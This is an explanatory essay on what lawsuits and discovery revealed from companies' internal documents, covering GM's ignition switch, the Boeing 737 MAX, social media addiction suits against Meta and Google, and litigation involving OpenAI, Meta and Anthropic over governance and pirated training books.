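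GM commissioned this account, and a safety group called it flawed, as The Truth About Cars reported in *Barra Returns To Face Congress Post-Valukas Report* (2014). The account was still damaging to the company. GM engineers had known since at least 2004, ten years before the recall, that the cars could stall, and DeGiorgio had approved the better switch seven years before the family's lawyer asked about it.

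GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the defect, dismissed 15 employees and forfeited $900 million to settle a criminal case. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that GM would now treat any unexpected shutdown as a safety concern without waiting for proof of a link to accidents. GM first counted 13 deaths, but the compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124. Feinberg allowed circumstantial evidence because many of the wrecked cars no longer existed, so the figure is a judgment about who deserved payment, not an engineering finding on each crash.

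### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's best-known internal messages came out after it gave records to Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which were both investigating, rather than through a civil suit. Messages from 2016 became public in October 2019. In them, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague that the flight-control software MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing had given these messages to the Justice Department months before it gave them to the FAA, which certifies aircraft. It sent the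 FAA a second batch on December 23, the day it ousted its chief executive (Fortune, 2019). More than 100 pages became public on January 9, 2020.

In one message, a Boeing employee wrote that the 737 Max "is designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys." Another employee admitted to "covering up" something the year before. *Boeing worker on Max* (Gates and Kamb, 2020) reports that the messages also showed Boeing had spent several years fighting off any requirement for more than minimal pilot training. Such a requirement would have made airlines pay for simulator sessions, making the plane less attractive to buy.

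About three years passed between Forkner's messages and their release. Regulators had already grounded the plane in March 2019 because of the crashes, so the messages did not cause the grounding. They may have had some effect on training. Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training two days before the January messages became public, and the FAA and Congress already had them by then. The plane returned to service in the United States after November 2020 with revised software and new training requirements, and Congress tightened the certification law that December.

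The employees' messages revealed little about what Boeing's directors knew. To find out, shareholders used a Delaware law that lets them demand a company's books and records before they sue. They then sued the directors on the company's behalf. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). It held that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the crashes (The D&O Diary, 2021). The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no trial tested these allegations.

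| | Tobacco | GM ignition switch | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the records came out | A leak, then Minnesota's lawsuit | A family's lawsuit, then the recall and GM's own inquiry | Investigations by Congress and the FAA, then shareholders' demands |
| An important record | Scientists' reports linking smoking to cancer | Approval of a stronger switch under the old part number | Messages about limiting pilot training |
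| Time from knowledge to disclosure | 40 to 45 years | 7 to 10 years | About 3 years |
| What followed | Payments, advertising limits, a public archive | Recall, 124 death claims paid, $900 million forfeited | New training rules, a stricter certification law, a $237.5 million settlement |

### How much do such documents prove?

The public usually reads internal documents that someone has picked to make a case. Walburn's team copied only 1 to 2% of the pages in the Minneapolis depository, choosing them as trial exhibits. Much of the rest was what she calls "pure junk", including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The Minnesota Daily reported that the industry's lawyer David Bernick complained during the trial that the plaintiffs were taking documents out of context. This complaint is weaker for tobacco than it would be elsewhere, because the companies could present their own documents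 in court and anyone can now search the archive for the missing context. Nobody outside Boeing and the investigations can search Boeing's messages in the same way.

Large companies also produce many warnings, and most are false alarms. Suppose a carmaker has 100 parts in development and 5 of them have a deadly defect. Engineers write a worried email about 80% of the defective parts (4 emails) and 20% of the sound ones (19 emails). A manager who reads one of these 23 emails should put the chance that the part is defective at about 17%. After an accident, lawyers and reporters see only the email about the part that failed, so it looks like proof that the company knew about the defect.

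If a second warning comes from an independent source with the same track record, such as a separate test, the chance of a defect rises to about 46%. A third raises it to 77%. A colleague who merely repeats the first engineer's worry adds almost nothing. But the manager had a duty to act well before the third warning, because the 17% chance of a deadly defect after the first was ample reason to run a test. A single email can therefore be good evidence that the company was negligent even if it is poor evidence that the company knew of the defect.

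Vivid language in internal messages is a poor guide to their importance. The Boeing employee who wrote about clowns and monkeys had just been complaining about the flight management computer, which is separate from MCAS. The chair of the House committee investigating the plane called the January messages "incredibly damning" in *Chair DeFazio's Statement on Newly-Released Boeing Emails* (2020). The FAA found the tone of some of them disappointing but concluded that they revealed no new safety risks, according to Good Morning America. The FAA had certified the plane, so it had its own reputation to protect. But Forkner's messages also proved less than they first seemed to. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, the defense argued that the messages described a malfunctioning simulator, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

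Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 2004, GM's engineers generally did not regard stalling as a safety problem, because they assumed a driver could still steer to the side of the road. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a critic of GM, quotes Valukas on this point. The engineers who classified the early complaints apparently had not realized that a stalled car could also lose its airbags, which anyone reading those complaints today already knows. This does not excuse GM for later taking years to find out why airbags were failing to inflate in crashes that killed people.

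Evidence that a company knew of a danger is strongest when several independent warnings agree, when people with the power to act read them, and when someone recorded a decision. Exhibit 125, the Ford engineers' proposal to delay a fix for the Pinto, met the last two conditions. A company's own research, such as that on nicotine or DuPont's chemical C8, is also hard to dismiss as a stray remark. Efforts to hide records also suggest knowledge. In a handwritten note, Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, gave instructions to ship documents to a laboratory in Cologne and said he would destroy important letters sent to his home. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about the note, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

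Proving fraud also depends on whether the same person knew of the danger and made the false statement. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), which upheld most of Kessler's ruling, the D.C. Circuit looked at the state of mind of the employees who made, ordered or approved each statement. It allowed a judge to infer their intent from circumstances, including a pattern of company research that pointed to one conclusion. The tobacco papers satisfy this test well because the knowledge was widespread and lasted for decades. Fraud is harder to prove against GM, where one engineer knew that the part had changed and others knew about the airbags, because a plaintiff cannot simply add their knowledge together.

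Missing documents are harder still to interpret. In the Boeing case, the Delaware court reasoned that if the company's records contained no evidence that the board had monitored safety, it was fair to infer at that early stage that it had not. The law firm Weil (2021) advised directors to take note. The inference is more reliable for a board, which is expected to keep minutes, than for engineers, who settle many things in conversation and may have been told what not to write. GM, for example, gave its staff a list of words to avoid. Even the tobacco archive has gaps, because the companies still withhold some papers as privileged or as trade secrets.

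## What did the lawsuits against Meta and Google bring out?

Families, school districts and state governments have brought thousands of lawsuits against social media companies over harm to children and teenagers. The main defendants are Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), Snap (Snapchat) and ByteDance (TikTok). The plaintiffs argue that the companies built apps that young people could not stop using, and knew the harm this caused. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own research and messages.

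### How thousands of suits share one set of documents

Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, counted more than 3,300 suits in California state court and about 2,400 in federal court in June 2026. Until trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles manages the state cases and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland manages the federal ones.

Grouping the suits makes discovery more powerful. A company hands over its records once, and the lawyers for thousands of plaintiffs can share the cost of reading them. A search that a court might consider out of proportion to one family's claim is also easier to justify when thousands of claims depend on it.

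There are too many of these cases to try one by one, so the judges hold bellwether trials. These are early trials of a few cases, which help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

### Why Section 230 did not stop the cases

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. For years courts used it to dismiss suits before discovery. *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (Bond, 2026) describes the case of Matthew Herrick, who sued the dating app Grindr in 2017 after his ex-boyfriend used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. Herrick's lawyer argued that an app whose maker could not stop this was a defective product, but the courts dismissed the case.

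Judges later became more receptive to claims about design. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that showed users' speed and had played a part in deadly car crashes. Snap could have removed the filter without changing users' posts, so the claim did not treat the company as a publisher.

The social media plaintiffs make the same argument about endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Kuhl accepted it in June 2026, when she refused Meta and Google a new trial in the first case to reach a verdict. She ruled that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content. Meta responded that the theory is an attempt to get around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, and predicted that an appeals court would overturn the ruling.

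Meta's objection has some force, since an endless feed holds a teenager's attention only if it contains something she wants to see. The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on the legal theory behind the verdicts. If the Court rejects that theory, the verdicts could be overturned, however damaging the documents are.

### Two verdicts in one week

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She blamed the apps for her depression and distorted view of her body. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn young users of the dangers (Smith, 2026, *Legal expert calls verdict in social media addiction trial a promising development*).

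The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, made Meta responsible for 70% of it, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists the punitive damages as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million.

A $6 million award is negligible for either company, but at that amount each, the roughly 5,700 pending suits would cost the industry about $34 billion. This is a crude upper estimate because the first case was probably a strong one. Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, thinks the plaintiffs chose it strategically. He had expected higher punitive damages.

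A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and failed to protect young users from sexual predators. The jury counted thousands of violations of the state's consumer protection law, for a total penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings, and restrictions on AI chatbots.

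Both companies appealed the verdict in the Los Angeles case in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Other test cases have ended without a verdict. All four companies settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next, from Tucson, is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026). In the second state case, a Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta, which said it had paid him nothing, according to TechCrunch's *Plaintiff drops social media addiction lawsuit in second California state-level test trial* (2026).

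### The states' settlement

The largest sum came from a settlement that ended a federal trial in its second week. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. Four of the 29 (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta settled on August 26, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The settlement also ended a trial in Tennessee's courts.

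According to the first reports, 47 states were part of the deal. Meta (2026) lists 48, including Texas, along with the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico and Florida are not included.

The states put the price at up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta puts it at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is unconditional. It will pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The unconditional part comes to about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

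The main changes to the products, as California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes them, apply to users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications during school hours or late at night, with some exceptions such as direct messages;
- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
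- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalized.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has approved the agreement, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the agreement's age checks will threaten the privacy and anonymity of adults as well as children. In *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that the agreement leaves the personalized feed on unless a teenager turns it off.

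### What Frances Haugen leaked

Meta's research on teenagers first became public through a leak. Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company (then called Facebook), copied thousands of pages before she left in 2021. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September.

The best-known papers reported surveys of Instagram users. In one, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Senior executives had seen the research, according to the Journal. The company had also tested hiding like counts and found no clear improvement in overall wellbeing, but it offered this as an option in 2021. The states' settlement now makes hidden like counts the default for teenagers, although Meta's own research gives this remedy rather weak support.

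The company answered that the press had misread the surveys. The 32% was a share of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not of all girls. For 11 of the 12 problems covered, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

This correction is fair, because surveys of this kind record what teenagers believe about the app's effect on them and cannot establish what caused their distress. But body image was the exception among the twelve, and the company knew that before the public did.

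The leak also led to discovery. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Express Support for Congressional Hearings* (2021) records that state attorneys general cited the internal studies in an October 2021 letter to a Senate subcommittee. The states' lawsuit grew out of an investigation that followed the Journal's reports, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Without Haugen, the states might not have known what to ask for in discovery.

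### What discovery added

Haugen could copy only what she had access to before she left. Discovery gave the plaintiffs later records, private chats and sworn testimony from executives.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. The study became public in November 2025 through court filings reported by Reuters (reproduced in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The filings also describe staff telling a senior executive that the finding was sound.

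The plaintiffs compare this with an answer the company gave the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2020. The committee had asked whether the company could tell if heavier use by teenage girls went along with more signs of depression or anxiety. The plaintiffs allege that the company's answer was a lie.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and may feel better because they expect to. That is a real weakness, but a company that wanted the answer could have run a better study. Mercury was also about Facebook, so it is only indirect evidence about Instagram.

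In an internal chat, one Meta researcher called Instagram a drug and another replied that they were "basically pushers". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the exchange to the Los Angeles jury in his opening statement, along with Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino. Meta has accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

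Its complaint is strongest for these messages. The second researcher was apparently joking, and was talking about social media in general. The messages contain no measurements or decisions. But they suggest that, years before a jury heard the claim, people whose job was to study users thought of heavy use as something like addiction.

In 2021 Meta asked a large sample of Instagram users about harmful experiences on the app in the previous seven days. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed results to Zuckerberg and other executives that October. Béjar has said Zuckerberg never replied.

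Béjar took this survey to the press and Congress in November 2023, and the states quoted it in their complaint, so its disclosure can't be credited solely to Haugen's leak or to discovery.

Meta's published safety reports were much more reassuring than its surveys, because the reports estimated how often users viewed posts that broke its rules. The company says the two methods measure different things and that such surveys led it to add features like warnings before hurtful comments.

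Both figures can be accurate. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If the bad posts are spread evenly, about 63% of teenagers will see at least one every week, and Meta could still truthfully report that 99.95% of views are harmless. A parent would want to know the 63% figure. The survey also covered private messages and behavior that broke no rule, which the published figure did not include.

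**Children below the minimum age.** Instagram requires users to be at least 13. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the Los Angeles jury saw a Meta document that read "if we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. These documents are harder to dismiss as stray remarks, because the first proposed a strategy and the second contained a measurement.

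The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites internal figures, made public through litigation, showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of Meta's safety tools. Parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. These figures may be the most useful ones for a regulator because they show that optional protections reach very few users. Under the settlement, the daily limit and the night block are on by default, but the non-personalized feed is still optional.

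Other claims in the filings remain allegations. For example, according to a summary by Tech Oversight Project (2025), the plaintiffs describe a 2022 audit that found an Instagram feature had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers. Campaign groups and plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of the excerpts in circulation.

### Did the documents win the cases?

Juries do not give reasons, so the best guide to their reasoning is what each plaintiff had to prove. Kaley had to show that the companies were careless, that their carelessness was a substantial factor in her harm, and, for punitive damages, that they acted with something like conscious disregard for her safety.

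The internal documents are relevant to the first and third of these because they could show that the companies foresaw harm to children and carried on. But none of them explained why this woman became depressed. Meta and Google pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a cause.

To answer that, her lawyers needed testimony from her, from therapists and from other witnesses. She told the jury that she hurried to the school bathroom to check her likes and could not concentrate in class. Lanier unrolled a 35-foot collage of her selfies, many altered with beauty filters, in front of Zuckerberg.

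Expert witnesses also mattered, because the companies argued that science had not shown that social media causes mental illness. Seth Noar, an expert for the plaintiffs in the federal cases, concluded that the companies had not effectively warned teenagers or parents of the risks, according to exhibits listed by Tech Oversight Project (2026). An expert can reach that conclusion by examining the apps, without reading internal emails.

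The second state case also suggests that documents are not enough. The plaintiff's lawyers could draw on the same evidence about Meta, yet he dropped his claim against the company, apparently for no money. This is weak evidence, because his reasons are not public and he had already settled with the other three defendants. But it fits the view that a bellwether plaintiff's own history matters a great deal.

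Internal documents probably mattered more in New Mexico. The state accused Meta of deceiving the public, so it had to compare the company's public statements with what the company knew, and did not have to trace one person's illness to an app. Jurors watched Zuckerberg's recorded deposition, which was also obtained through discovery. The state had other evidence too, including accounts its investigators set up while posing as children.

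Meta's reasons for settling with the other states are less clear. Béjar had just testified that the company put profit ahead of safety. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on teenagers' wellbeing at Instagram, testified that his team had too little freedom to launch features that helped, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to "devastating evidence" at the trial and pending legislation in California. Another reason was the possible penalties, which Meta had told the court could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure was unlikely or impossible, but Calvert cites a report that the four states were seeking about $200 billion.

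### Will Meta have to open its files?

The terms that the attorneys general and Meta have announced do not require the company to publish its internal documents or research. An independent auditor will check whether Meta is keeping its promises and will have access to raw data, staff, and non-privileged "internal documents and communications". The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

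The public will see much less. The Knight-Georgetown Institute expects only non-confidential summaries of the auditor's work to be made public. The auditor may also measure the wrong thing. In the discussion *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence noted that the terms direct the auditor to check whether Meta imposes the time limits and age checks, not whether compulsive use falls. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute replied that the auditor and the states are free to add measures of harm to the work plan.

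Meta also announced that the agreement would create an independent research foundation, to which Meta would give data from users who consent. Cooper could not find this promise in the settlement. Unless it appears in another binding document, the states may be unable to enforce it.

Earlier settlements went further in making company documents public. Minnesota's agreement with the tobacco companies opened their document depositories to the public. *How industry documents are made public matters* (2021) points out that a North Carolina settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul and several opioid settlements also released discovery documents. The Meta documents already unsealed or shown at trial remain available. The states' deal did not end the private suits and school-district cases, so the rest may still come out there, but each plaintiff who settles before trial makes that less likely.

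## What have lawsuits revealed about AI companies?

Far fewer lawsuits against AI companies have reached trial than lawsuits against older industries. A legal dispute among the founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, exposed the most internal messages. Copyright owners have also obtained revealing records from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, but those cases have revealed much less so far.

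### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following year, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

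Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit conversion, remove both men from their posts, and order payments of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also feared early on that Musk would use discovery to learn about its technology. OpenAI asked the court to police his requests closely.

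Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also manages the federal social media cases. On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). One of Musk's lawyers promised an appeal.

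The time limit for suing was three years, so the verdict depended on what Musk had known and when he had known it. According to Schrager in the Daily Journal, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's complaint that Musk had tried to hire away its staff.

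Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but by then the case had made private communications public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University called it a reminder that "discovery can be the real trial". In Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class*, she counts hundreds of emails, texts, chat messages and diary entries among the material released.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails from court filings and OpenAI's own blog posts. Many of the founders' other early emails are about names, money and who would be in charge.

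**Brockman's diary.** In discovery, Musk's lawyers obtained the private notes of Brockman, now OpenAI's president. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. A professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed still doubted that Musk could prove fraud unless someone had explicitly promised him that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary.

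OpenAI answered with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts around the lines Musk's lawyers had quoted. In one case the missing context changes the meaning. Musk's filing described him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor". In the full call notes, he went on to say "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". B-corps and C-corps are both kinds of for-profit company.

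A second passage is harder to interpret. Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers read this as an admission. OpenAI says that Musk was demanding such a commitment, and that Brockman and Sutskever saw it would be deceptive and never gave it. Just before that line, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed", which fits OpenAI's account. But in the same entry he predicted that Musk would "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI, like Musk's lawyers, chose which extracts to quote.

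These exhibits are about money, control and honesty between founders. They relate to danger only indirectly, through the question of who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman testified that Musk wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to Musk's children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

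### Did OpenAI skip a safety review?

Musk's lawyers also tried to show that OpenAI had grown careless about safety. Much of their evidence concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then took him back within days.

Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever, then chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Musk's lawyers questioned him about it on October 1, 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. A copy survived and became Exhibit 19. Sutskever had also written a similar memo about Brockman. His lawyers had a copy, but Musk's side had not received it. When Musk's lawyer complained, Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had asked for it.

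One section of the memo concerned OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. The section accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the need to review GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI released the model in November 2023.

Murati supported the accusation under oath. In video testimony played on May 6, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

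This is the trial's most specific evidence about a safety procedure. But the memo and the testimony both rely on Murati, who gave Sutskever the story and its screenshots. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he admitted that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or whether Altman had opposed a review. The Wall Street Journal had already described the episode in March 2025, so the trial added a named witness under oath.

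Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released the model without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. If Molo's account is accurate, Schizer is right, because a review that the chief executive can skip will not reliably catch a dangerous model. But Schizer was only assuming that the account was accurate, and the jury never had to decide whether it was.

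Other witnesses described weak oversight more generally:

- Tasha McCauley, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what he told it.
- Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies.
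- Rosie Campbell, a former employee, said OpenAI had dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. Both closures had been in the news in 2024.

The evidence was mixed. Murati said Altman had created chaos, but that she had wanted him to stay because the company was close to falling apart. In 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's investigation, but not the full report. According to the summary, the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. This is consistent with the directors' testimony, because their main complaint was that they could not rely on Altman's word, which would also make it hard for them to oversee safety.

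One exhibit shows how OpenAI's leaders weighed the risk of releasing a model. In an October 1, 2022 email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Altman wrote to the board about publishing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 and small enough to run on a home computer. He wanted to act before a rival did, and expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Because GPT-3 was two and a half years old, he wrote, "we don't believe it presents much real risk". He then asked for objections.

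The email contains one sentence about risk and several about competitive reasons. That is not necessarily careless, since GPT-3 had been in use for years without a disaster and Altman said the subject would come up at the next board meeting. The email would be much more worrying if it were about a model as advanced as any that could be built at the time.

The best-known message from the trial was about the struggle over Altman's job, not safety. During his brief dismissal, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) notes that the exchange inspired many internet jokes.

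Musk presented himself as a defender of AI safety, testifying that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the control of anyone who hoped to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer then confronted him about having called the company's safety team "jackasses". *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he also admitted not knowing what "safety cards" are, although his own company, xAI, issues them. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled out existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

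### The deleted library of pirated books

In the copyright cases, plaintiffs look for messages showing that a company knew it was breaking the law. Under the federal copyright statute, an owner can ask for an amount per work, normally $750 to $30,000, instead of proving a loss. The limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, which means the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. For 500,000 books, a finding of willfulness would raise the maximum award from $15 billion to $75 billion.

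OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, an online collection of pirated works, and deleted the data in 2022. Authors and publishers who later sued in federal court in Manhattan wanted to know why. OpenAI first told them that it had deleted the books because of "non-use". It then withdrew that explanation and argued that attorney-client privilege covered its reasons.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' two arguments for obtaining the messages despite OpenAI's claim of privilege. They contended that OpenAI had waived privilege by disclosing one harmless reason while hiding the rest. The federal appeals court that covers Manhattan does not let a company disclose privileged material selectively. The plaintiffs also invoked the crime-fraud exception, arguing that the messages might reveal criminal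 infringement or deliberate destruction of evidence. One lawyer called this the "nuclear option" and said he had never seen anyone try it in a copyright case.

The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, mostly sided with the plaintiffs. In early October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the employee messages about the deletion that it had claimed were privileged. In November she ordered it to hand over its communications with its in-house lawyers about the deletion as well. She found that OpenAI had kept changing its position on what was privileged, and that it could not claim to have acted in good faith while withholding the messages needed to test that claim. OpenAI said it would appeal to the district judge.

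When OpenAI deleted the books in 2022, it had a duty to keep them only if a lawsuit was reasonably foreseeable. The first authors did not sue until 2023, but if OpenAI deleted the books because its lawyers expected such suits, the duty had probably already begun. OpenAI could argue that nobody was thinking about litigation, but that would make it harder to explain why its reasons for the deletion were legal advice. If the court finds that OpenAI destroyed evidence to keep it from the authors, it could tell jurors to assume the lost data would have hurt OpenAI's case, or even enter judgment against the company.

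The law professor Rebecca Roiphe asked why OpenAI was fighting so hard to withhold the lawyers' messages if they confirmed its innocent explanation. Her question is reasonable, but OpenAI's resistance alone proves little. A company has a reason to withhold even harmless messages, because giving up privilege in one case may cause it to lose privilege in others.

### What Meta and Anthropic employees wrote about piracy

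In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria refused to keep much of the evidence sealed, finding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets. Documents released in early 2025 included an engineer's remark that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". People who download a file by torrenting usually also upload parts of it to others. According to another document, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after someone raised the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The document also warned that press coverage of a dataset "we know to be pirated" could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

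Meta nevertheless won the main part of the case. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that its training was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Fair use depends largely on whether the copies hurt the market for the originals, and the authors had offered too little evidence that they did. Proof that Meta's staff knew the books were pirated could not substitute for that evidence. The judge left open a separate claim that Meta had illegally distributed books while torrenting them.

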